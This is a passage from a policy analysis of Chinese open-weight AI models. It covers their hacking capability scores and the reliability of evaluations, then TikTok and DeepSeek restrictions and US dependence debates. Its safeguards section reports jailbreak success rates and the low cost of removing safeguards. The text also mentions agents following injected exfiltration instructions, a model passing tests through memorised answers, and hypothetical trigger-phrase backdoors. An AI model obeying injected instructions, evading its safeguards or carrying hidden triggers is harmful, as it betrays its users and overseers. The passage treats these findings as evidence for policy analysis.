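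The best American models had also advanced beyond Mythos Preview by September, so matching it did not mean matching them. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but it still trailed the leading models.

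In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lag no longer held in cybersecurity, citing Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's broader measure still showed a six-month lag, but a model six months behind could now be dangerous.

### Was Mythos Preview a fair yardstick?

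If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, a model that matched it would be less alarming. The company had some reason to exaggerate, since calling a product too dangerous to sell to everyone implies that it is very capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It remained unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better in practice at finding flaws.

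CAISI's July figures support the same conclusion. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5, which was already public, did at least as well on the hacking puzzles. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. The security company Aisle said its system beat Mythos in several tests, though Aisle has a product to sell too.

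Anthropic was right to be alarmed about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, and several testers have found that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. The case that either model greatly increased the danger by finding new flaws is weaker.

### How far to trust the scores

Testers can greatly underestimate a model if they don't set it up well, a problem they call under-elicitation. When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor. It had never used the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how its software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. An official who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model was harmless.

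UK AISI concedes that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it didn't tune its tests to them. Its joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI covered only a few tasks because of how the model was hosted, and the overall estimate of the model's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and first confirmed that it could reproduce the company's published scores on two other tests. Even so, an attacker can spend months on a single model, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it's dangerous.

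A model can also score too high because it has memorised the answers. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included the fixes, or even finished exploits. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test by Irregular, in which the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also used memorised code. The best evidence that GLM-5.3 can handle unfamiliar flaws is therefore Anthropic's one-day browser test, which is a single case from an interested party.

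ExploitBench also tests V8 without the other protections of a real browser. Japan's institute warns that success on the test doesn't amount to taking over somebody's computer.

Secret tests reduce the problem of memorised answers, but outsiders can't check the results. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its model between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI may well have the better measurement, because Z.ai can't have trained on the questions. But a government that wants to restrict a product should have at least one result that others can repeat. The US government has such a result for hacking, where CAISI and the Japanese institute, working separately with ExploitBench, scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and 21.0%.

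This agreement also reduces much of the worry about CAISI being part of a department that promotes American AI. The department has reasons to want Chinese models to look both inferior and dangerous, and a hacking score can't easily do both. CAISI has also published results that favour Z.ai, including that none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried could hijack an agent running GLM-5.2. Political pressure seems more likely to affect what CAISI tests and how the Commerce Secretary describes the results than to affect the scores.

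The public test results for Chinese models are much weaker evidence of danger when it comes to biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct or would help anyone make a weapon.

### Safeguards

GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI simply asked it to build exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their usual protections. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200, while the House committees put it at a few thousand dollars.

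These results make the capability scores more worrying than they look. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. An attacker might therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

An American open-weight model as capable as a Chinese one would pose nearly the same risk, because users could often strip its safeguards just as easily. The test results therefore support a rule based on a model's capabilities much better than one based on its country of origin.

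Developers have one safeguard that still works after release, which is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and no developer will want to remove that.

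### Have attackers used these models?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

The scarcity of public reports of GLM-5.3 being misused after a month only slightly weakens the case that the model is dangerous. A closed lab can see when a customer misuses its model and can publish what it finds. An attacker who runs an open model privately leaves no such record, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, and for others to discover it and trace it to a particular model. We would expect few public reports by then whether or not GLM-5.3 was dangerous.

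The House committees cite a case from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

This doesn't contradict Lambert, whose point was about GLM-5.3. It is good evidence that attackers use Chinese open models against important targets, but weaker evidence of marginal risk. To establish marginal risk, investigators would have to show that the attacker couldn't have done the same with another model or with ordinary tools. DeepSeek's models had scored well below the leaders in government tests, so either the banks had weak defences or an attacker with good tools doesn't need an especially capable model.

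The second explanation would fit Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe argues that most criminal groups aren't held up by any one difficult task, such as writing an exploit, and would gain more from a private assistant that is reasonably good at every stage of a break-in. If Saxe is right, The Last Ones is a better guide to the danger than ExploitBench, and models like GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 deserved more concern than their exploit scores suggested.

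By the end of October Lambert was less sure. Within a few days, researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws, including one in the web language PHP and others in the coding platform GitLab, that people spoke of "Black October". Lambert described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). But according to The Next Web, audits using OpenAI and Google models found the PHP flaws, so that episode is evidence about AI and hacking in general and doesn't show that open models caused the trouble.

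### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage because they are far more numerous, have more computing power, and control the software under attack. Anthropic's partners used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

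Z.ai emphasises this benefit, and its figures need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's. It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian company noze, counted only 53 that Z.ai had disclosed by mid-August, and partner organisations had submitted many of those. Raw counts can also mislead. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, a test on which Z.ai reports a leading score, manual checking of 759 crashes confirmed nine new flaws.

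Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models is a better example, because closed models had refused to do the same work. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats it as clear proof that open models make defence easier. The case does show that a defender can need a model that no supplier can block, but not that the model had to be Chinese, or that it had to be good at building exploits, since the job was to read logs. A closed lab could also have met the need by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

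Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on which skill improves. Better flaw-finding helps software makers, who can search their own code before release, while better exploit-building is more useful to attackers. ExploitBench gives the model both the flawed program and the official repair, which is roughly what an attacker has on the day a software company publishes an update. GLM-5.3 got through all 41 tasks in about 74 hours of computing, at an estimated cost of $679. Organisations that install updates within hours face little risk from this, but many take weeks.

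Lawfare argued in June that governments can't keep dangerous open models from attackers and should put more effort into securing government and private systems. UK AISI draws a similar lesson from the fact that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders a few months to prepare. Japan's institute suggests that companies use test results like these to decide which flaws to fix first, though it hasn't yet tested whether that works.

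## Foreign apps and user data in the TikTok and DeepSeek bans

Governments restricted Chinese apps long before anyone measured how well Chinese models could hack. Their main worry was what an app's owner could learn about its users, but their orders often ran three claims together:

- the app sends its users' data to a place where a foreign government can get it;
- the foreign government can steer what users see;
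- the AI model behind the app is dangerous in itself.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

### Where the model runs

Anyone who types a question into DeepSeek's own app sends it to servers in China. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), one reason was that Chinese law gives the state extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. This objection would apply even if DeepSeek itself meant no harm.

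The same weights running on an American server don't send anything to China, because the prompt goes only to whoever runs the server. Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day on US-based infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That setup should keep Alibaba from seeing any of those interactions.

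Microsoft has treated DeepSeek's app and its model weights differently. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company barred employees from using the app because of where the data went and the risk of propaganda. At the time, Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its cloud.

Data can still leak from a model that runs locally. The software that loads the weights may contain malicious code. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular American library that let a doctored configuration file run malicious code. An agent with internet access may also follow an outsider's instruction to send files away, and in CAISI's tests DeepSeek's models did this far more readily than American ones. A company can reduce both risks by inspecting the code and limiting what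 the agent can reach, but it can't take similar precautions with a server in China.

Steering is more complicated because some of it is in the weights. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. But a published model's bias is fixed at release, and anyone can test for it or try to train it out, as the American search company Perplexity tried to do with R1 in February 2025. The operator of a hosted app can change its output every day and vary it between users without outsiders noticing.

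### The evidence against TikTok

That kind of steering was a large part of the case against TikTok, whose recommendation system chooses each user's next video. The 2024 law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that carried the app would risk fines of up to $5,000 per user.

There was fairly good public evidence that ByteDance staff could misuse American users' data. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of internal meetings in which TikTok employees said that colleagues in China had repeatedly accessed this data. That December ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up the data of two journalists to find out who was leaking to them. It dismissed four people, two of them in China. The admission is strong evidence that staff could misuse the data, because ByteDance had a clear interest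 in denying it. It isn't evidence that the Chinese government had misused the data, since the employees were trying to protect the company.

The evidence of content manipulation was much weaker. The US government conceded in court that it had no specific intelligence that Beijing had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it said the company had censored content elsewhere at China's demand. A 2023 study by the Network Contagion Research Institute found that, relative to other topics, TikTok had far fewer posts than Instagram on topics like Tibet and Tiananmen. Critics replied that Instagram is years older and has different users, which could explain at least some of the gap.

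China might leave TikTok's feed alone for years and manipulate it only during a crisis over Taiwan, so the absence of past interference is only limited reassurance. But the same argument would apply to any app with a Chinese owner, regardless of its record. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 based on the concern that China could collect American users' data.

### A year of delays and a sale

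The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well under way. President Trump took office the day after the deadline, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and then kept postponing enforcement. Tokmakov (2026), in *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026*, counts five executive orders. The last, in September 2025, moved the deadline from December 16 to January 23, 2026, according to Chain Store Age. The sale closed on January 22, a year and three days after the date Congress had set.

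The delay suggests that the President thought the danger could wait, which makes it harder to defend the law as urgent. The danger may still have been real, because a government might accept a risk for a while to get a better bargain.

Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that three managing investors together own 45% of the new company. They are the American software and cloud company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), just under the 20% at which the law would count the company as controlled by a foreign adversary. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold most of the rest. Tokmakov puts the deal's value at $14 billion.

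ByteDance transferred only parts of TikTok's American business. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Completes Spinoff to Operate in US* reports that the new company moderates content and protects American users' data, and that one of its seven board seats belongs to Shou Chew, TikTok's global chief executive, who still runs the rest of the app for ByteDance. ByteDance keeps advertising and online shopping. It also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which is supposed to retrain it on American data in Oracle's cloud.

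The TikTok sale addresses the concern about user data better than the concern about steering what users see. The law barred cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, and licensing the algorithm looks much like cooperation. But the law let the President decide whether a sale qualified, and Trump decided that this one did.

The arrangement also resembles one that the government had already rejected. Under a plan called Project Texas, TikTok had offered to keep American data on Oracle's servers, let Oracle inspect its code, and give the government power to shut the app down. Officials answered that nobody could reliably check some two billion lines of code. The new owners may have the same trouble checking an algorithm that ByteDance wrote, although they have a stronger reason to check it because they now own most of the company.

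### What TikTok's competitors did

Taylor Lorenz and Drew Harwell reported in the *Washington Post* in March 2022 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had paid Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against TikTok. The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers without disclosing Meta's role. It also promoted stories about dangerous TikTok trends among teenagers, some of which had begun on Facebook. A director at the firm wrote in an internal email of wanting to convey that Meta was the current punching bag but TikTok was the real threat, especially as a foreign-owned app. A Meta spokesman defended the campaign, saying that all platforms should face scrutiny that matches their growing success.

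The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had raised the threat from Chinese internet companies with Trump at a private dinner in 2019 and had discussed TikTok with several senators.

Meta had a lot to gain from an American ban on TikTok. India banned the app in June 2020, when it had around 200 million users there, and Instagram launched its competing product, Reels, in the country within about a week. YouTube followed in September with Shorts, a similar service. An American ban would probably have sent many users to Reels and Shorts too.

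By Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, this evidence shows intent and some effort, but not that Meta caused the law. The campaign became public two years before Congress voted, and lawmakers had plenty of other reasons to act, including classified briefings. There were also financial interests on the other side. Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, co-founded a trading firm that owned a large stake in ByteDance. In March 2024 Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, came out against a ban, saying it would help Facebook.

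Meta gained little from the law because TikTok kept its users. Oracle gained much more, taking a 15% stake and continuing to host TikTok. But Oracle had warned its shareholders in 2024 that a ban would hurt its revenue, so it did not clearly stand to gain from the law's passage.

### Privacy orders and device bans against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart in late January 2025, and within three weeks governments on several continents had acted against it. Their measures differed considerably, though news reports often called them all bans.

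| Place | What happened in early 2025 | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Order under general privacy law |
| South Korea | DeepSeek paused new downloads at the privacy regulator's urging, then resumed them in April | Remedy under general privacy law |
| South Korea | Several ministries blocked the app on their computers | Government-device ban |
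| Taiwan | The government told public agencies not to use DeepSeek | Government-use ban |
| Australia | The government ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products | Government-device ban |
| Texas, New York, Virginia | Governors barred the app from state devices | Government-device ban |

The privacy orders applied rules that apply to every company. DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that European law didn't cover it, and the regulator disagreed. The regulator had also blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, so it would be hard to accuse it of protecting American firms, and Italy had no comparable chatbot to protect. The South Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. From an order like this, a company can learn what it did wrong and how to fix it. DeepSeek changed its practices,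 and the app came back.

A device ban gives the company no such route, but it binds only the government's staff and contractors. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) bans DeepSeek's applications on state equipment and bars people from using them over the state's wireless networks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* (2025), the order cited unencrypted data, possible access by the Chinese government, and the model's failure to block harmful prompts. The last concern is relevant to criminals who use the model but hardly to state clerks.

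None of these governments made it illegal for a private person to download the weights. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed extending the restrictions beyond DeepSeek to other Chinese models, but only on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

### Federal rules and stalled bills

Congress also began with the app. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in February 2025, would remove DeepSeek's app from federal agencies' technology, much as a 2022 law removed TikTok from federal devices. As of June 2026, the House bill hadn't moved since its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025).

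Broader measures have largely overtaken it. The defence act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove any AI "developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. The text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, also bars contractors from using such AI in their Pentagon work, with waivers for research, testing and critical missions. The ban applies wherever the model runs, so it covers downloaded weights too. The same act keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes.

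The DHS order, which became public in October 2026, covers civilian agencies and extends to outside companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Most of the reasons that Bot Mutiny reports don't apply to those products, because they concern the location of DeepSeek's servers, the personal details users give when they open an account, and security holes in the iPhone app. Only the statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" would apply to weights on an American server, and "may" makes it a weak finding. The order is also hard to enforce, for the same reasons as other bans on open weights.

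Companies could try to use the procedure behind the order against competitors. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the order, accepts referrals from outside the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). There is no public sign that a competitor referred DeepSeek. The order is dated July 24 and gives agencies 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended before the order became public.

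A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would require a public list of AI models from adversary countries and keep those models out of federal agencies. Members of both parties sponsored it in 2025, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). It had not passed by October 2026, when one of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, promoted it again in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

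### Huawei and DJI

Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee see Chinese AI as a repeat of two earlier cases: Huawei and ZTE's network equipment, and DJI's drones. They argue that in both cases, cheap Chinese products spread through the United States while the US government ignored the warnings.

The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei in 2012, largely because the company had not answered the committee's questions properly and might have to obey Beijing. The committee kept some of its evidence classified, and the best public evidence came later from Britain, where a government-supervised centre spent years examining Huawei's code. The centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic engineering faults in 2019. Such faults are a real security problem because any skilled attacker can exploit them, but they don't prove that Huawei built a backdoor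 for Beijing, and British officials didn't think Chinese state interference had caused them.

The *Washington Post* reported in 2012 that Cisco, an American competitor in the network business, had circulated a sales document that used the national security argument against Huawei. But no American firm was a major maker of the radio equipment for mobile networks, so Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland got much of the business. This makes simple protectionism a less likely explanation for the American policy.

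Small rural carriers had bought most of the Chinese equipment and couldn't afford to replace it. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and the programme grew to roughly $5 billion. The committees' strongest point is that an early ban on purchases would have cost far less.

The case against DJI's drones was weaker. In 2017 a Homeland Security office in Los Angeles claimed, with moderate confidence, that DJI was passing American data to the Chinese government. The claim relied partly on an unnamed source in the drone industry, who may have been a competitor. In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton examined three DJI models for an American drone company and found no sign that they sent data to China. Congress later ordered a government security audit, but no agency had completed one when federal restrictions began in December 2025. The restrictions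 applied to new foreign-made drones generally, not only Chinese ones, which gave American makers such as Skydio a wider advantage than the concern about China could justify. Florida had already grounded its agencies' Chinese drones in 2023. It set aside $25 million to replace a fleet that officials valued at around $200 million.

Huawei's equipment is a good precedent for a hosted app because the maker sends updates and may keep some access to the product after the sale. That precedent applies poorly to data concerns about weights on an American server, since DeepSeek can't reach a copy that somebody else runs. The committees separately worry about how hard such a model would be to replace.

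### A device ban and a nationwide ban

The case for keeping DeepSeek's app off government devices is strong. The evidence comes from DeepSeek's own privacy policy, which states that it stores data in China, and from a South Korean regulator that had nothing to gain from an American ban. A ban also addresses the threat, at least on work devices, by preventing officials from pasting confidential memos into the app.

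The DeepSeek ban does less well on equal treatment. Other Chinese chatbots that run on servers in China raise the same worry, so a rule that names only DeepSeek is too narrow. The fairest rule would keep government data out of every outside service that an agency hasn't approved, including American ones. The DHS order is also too broad, because it doesn't exempt weights that run on the government's own computers. Competitors gain a few federal sales from the order, and perhaps more from its example. Private firms may now avoid Chinese models too, according to experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

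A nationwide ban on TikTok is harder to justify on every question. There was good evidence that ByteDance's staff could misuse data, but no public evidence that China had used the data or steered the American feed. It was also doubtful how much data the ban would protect. In the days before the January 2025 deadline, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined RedNote, another Chinese app. A foreign government could also get much of the same information from data brokers, companies that trade in personal details, though Congress partly closed that gap by restricting their sales to adversary countries in the same package of laws.

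American apps collect similar data, and their owners can also steer what users see. Those owners don't answer to Beijing, so treating their apps differently is defensible, but a general privacy law would have covered all the apps and left a Chinese owner with less data to pass on. Project Texas was another option narrower than a ban, if officials could have found a way to verify it. Others stood to gain enormously, Meta and YouTube in users and TikTok's buyers in equity.

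The answers differ mainly because of whose choice the government is making. With a device ban, it acts as an employer protecting its own information. If it has misjudged the risk, its staff must use a different chatbot at work but can still use DeepSeek at home. A nationwide ban overrides the choices of some 200 million users, most of whom have no secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want, and a mistake can hand a whole market to a competitor. A plausible risk is enough to justify a device ban, but a nationwide ban should require evidence of actual misuse, or at least proof that no safeguard short of a sale would work.

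## Dependence on Chinese models and the fight over a US ban

A company that runs a Chinese model on an American server can keep its customers' data out of China and still come to rely on the model. According to the dependence claim, this reliance will eventually hurt the company or the country. Cheap Chinese models will become part of American products and be expensive to remove. Then the developer will demand new terms, the model will turn out to have harmful behaviour that nobody had noticed, or China will cut off access.

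The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China make this claim in their joint report of November 20, 2026, on American companies' use of Chinese models. As evidence of China's intentions, they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy, who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption would give Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". But the amount of leverage depends on how hard the models are to replace.

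### New terms, hidden behaviour and withdrawal

A developer can't easily raise the price of a model customers have already downloaded. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the House report, notes that a downloaded model can stay in use even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from a law and economics blog, argues that a firm engaged in predatory pricing sells below cost and needs a way to recover its losses once its competitors are weaker, and that it is hard to see how a lab that gives its models away could do so.

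The committees reply that Chinese developers have already begun to charge. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A company that wants the next version may pay rather than rebuild its product around another model, so the developer can charge up to roughly the cost of switching.

Switching away from Chinese models seems fairly easy for DoorDash. It told the committees that one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has a reason to play down its dependence, since it wants to keep using these models. Even so, its estimate for the hardest case is six months, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment took years and billions of dollars.

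Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry because it comes with the weights, wherever they run. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That could be a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics, so it isn't proof of sabotage. But a developer could deliberately train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase could easily miss the behaviour.

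China has already shown signs that it may withhold future models. Reuters reported on July 7, 2026, that Beijing was considering export controls on them, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access, and the options went as far as barring public release (CNAS, 2026). In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that the most powerful Chinese models won't remain freely downloadable.

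American companies would keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded but miss the next version. The harm would grow each year as their models fell behind, but they would have time to switch. Customers of a closed model can lose it overnight. In June 2026, export controls forced two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). A company that uses downloaded Chinese weights is therefore less exposed to sudden withdrawal than one that relies on a single American supplier.

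### How widely American companies use them

Estimates of the Chinese share differ widely because they count different things.

| What someone counted | Result | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year | Chinese models made up 41% | Closed models, and whether anyone used the copy |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, an AI marketplace, in October 2026 | The three most popular models were all Chinese | Work that goes straight to a lab or runs on a company's own servers |
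| Chinese model families on which DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs | 25 | How much of DoorDash's work they do |
| Payments by Airbnb and DoorDash to Chinese developers | None | All use of free weights |

Download counts don't show how much a model is used, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a student may download ten models just to compare them. OpenRouter measures actual use, but its customers can switch models easily and so probably care more about price than most companies do.

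Besides the assistant that talks to guests and hosts, Airbnb has a version of Qwen that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Yet the company told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". Both may be true, since a large company can use AI for many things.

Some customers can't tell that they are using a Chinese model. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the base model. Reuters also found a US government website that used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

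Chinese models are popular among people who want open weights. The House report cites a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. But none of these figures measures the share of important American work that would stop without Chinese models, which is the number most needed to support the claim of dependence.

### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

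OpenAI made the dependence argument well before Congress investigated. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House a 15-page submission in response to its request for ideas for an AI plan. The submission compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned of "significant risk" in building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate the models.

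OpenAI proposed revising a Biden-era export rule that sorted countries into three tiers, with American allies in the top one. To protect American intellectual property in those allies' data centres, it suggested security requirements that "could include" a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". The request was rather unclear, and narrower than the ban on Chinese models that news reports said OpenAI wanted.

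OpenAI's proposed ban might cover every Chinese model or only those with the problems it describes. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's hosted service, its open models or both. The privacy objection fits the hosted service much better than the open models. OpenAI's submission did not ask the government to stop ordinary American companies from downloading DeepSeek's weights, though a ban in data centres could have kept cloud companies from running them for customers.

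The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) accused OpenAI of using democratic language to disguise protectionism. OpenAI's submission to the White House partly supports this charge, since it divided the world into addressable markets and proposed that any controls on model weights favour American models over Chinese ones. But the White House had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, so a commercial answer was unsurprising.

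OpenAI also proposed that the government test foreign models for back doors, which would address hidden behaviour without a ban. CAISI was later told to evaluate foreign models, though officials could easily have come up with the idea without OpenAI.

### The drafts of 2025 and their return after Kimi K3

Government officials went further than OpenAI's public request. Besides drafting the advisory and the supply-chain rules in 2025, they considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger, so cautious cloud companies would probably have treated such an order as a ban.

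All of this comes from unnamed sources. One, close to the administration, told Axios about the Entity List, the advisory and the liability order, and another described the supply-chain rules. Officials who opposed new regulation stopped all four measures, but some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the summer of 2026.

Interest in restrictions was growing before Kimi K3 came out. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* on July 15 that people in Washington had been talking for weeks about a White House move. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3, and officials accused the company of copying Anthropic.

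The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* investigation of what followed. The White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce debated how far to intervene. Five current and former officials in government and industry said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

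### Dean Ball's "regulatory risk"

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X on July 17 that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in infrastructure such as chips and data centres. According to cloudmagazin (2026), the reasoning is that a lab can't earn back the billions it spent on training a leading model if a free competitor soon matches it, so investors will stop funding the next one.

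This argument is about profits and would apply just as well to a harmless open model made in America. It may still be a good argument. Governments grant patents for much the same reason, to let inventors recover their costs. But patents expire and are granted only under published conditions, whereas a security ban could protect the labs' profits indefinitely without any public debate about how much protection they need.

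Ball also wrote that the government might discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, by creating "regulatory risk" around them. Truth on the Market presents this as a prediction of what the administration might do, but the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, citing TechCrunch, reports in *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026) that Ball proposed the idea and retracted it after criticism. An executive has some interest in a policy that would help their company whether they predict it or propose it, but only a proposal would be evidence of lobbying.

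Truth on the Market's objection applies to the policy regardless of who thought of it. A company that accuses a foreign competitor of selling below cost normally has to prove underpricing and injury. Officials can drive customers away from Chinese models without proving anything, by hinting that using them may lead to trouble.

Many officials attributed Kimi K3's quality to copying, but Lawfare reports that Ball doubted that it "can be explained away by distillation". This opinion deserves more weight than Ball's case against open models because it went against OpenAI's complaints about distillation at the time.

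### The open-weights letter

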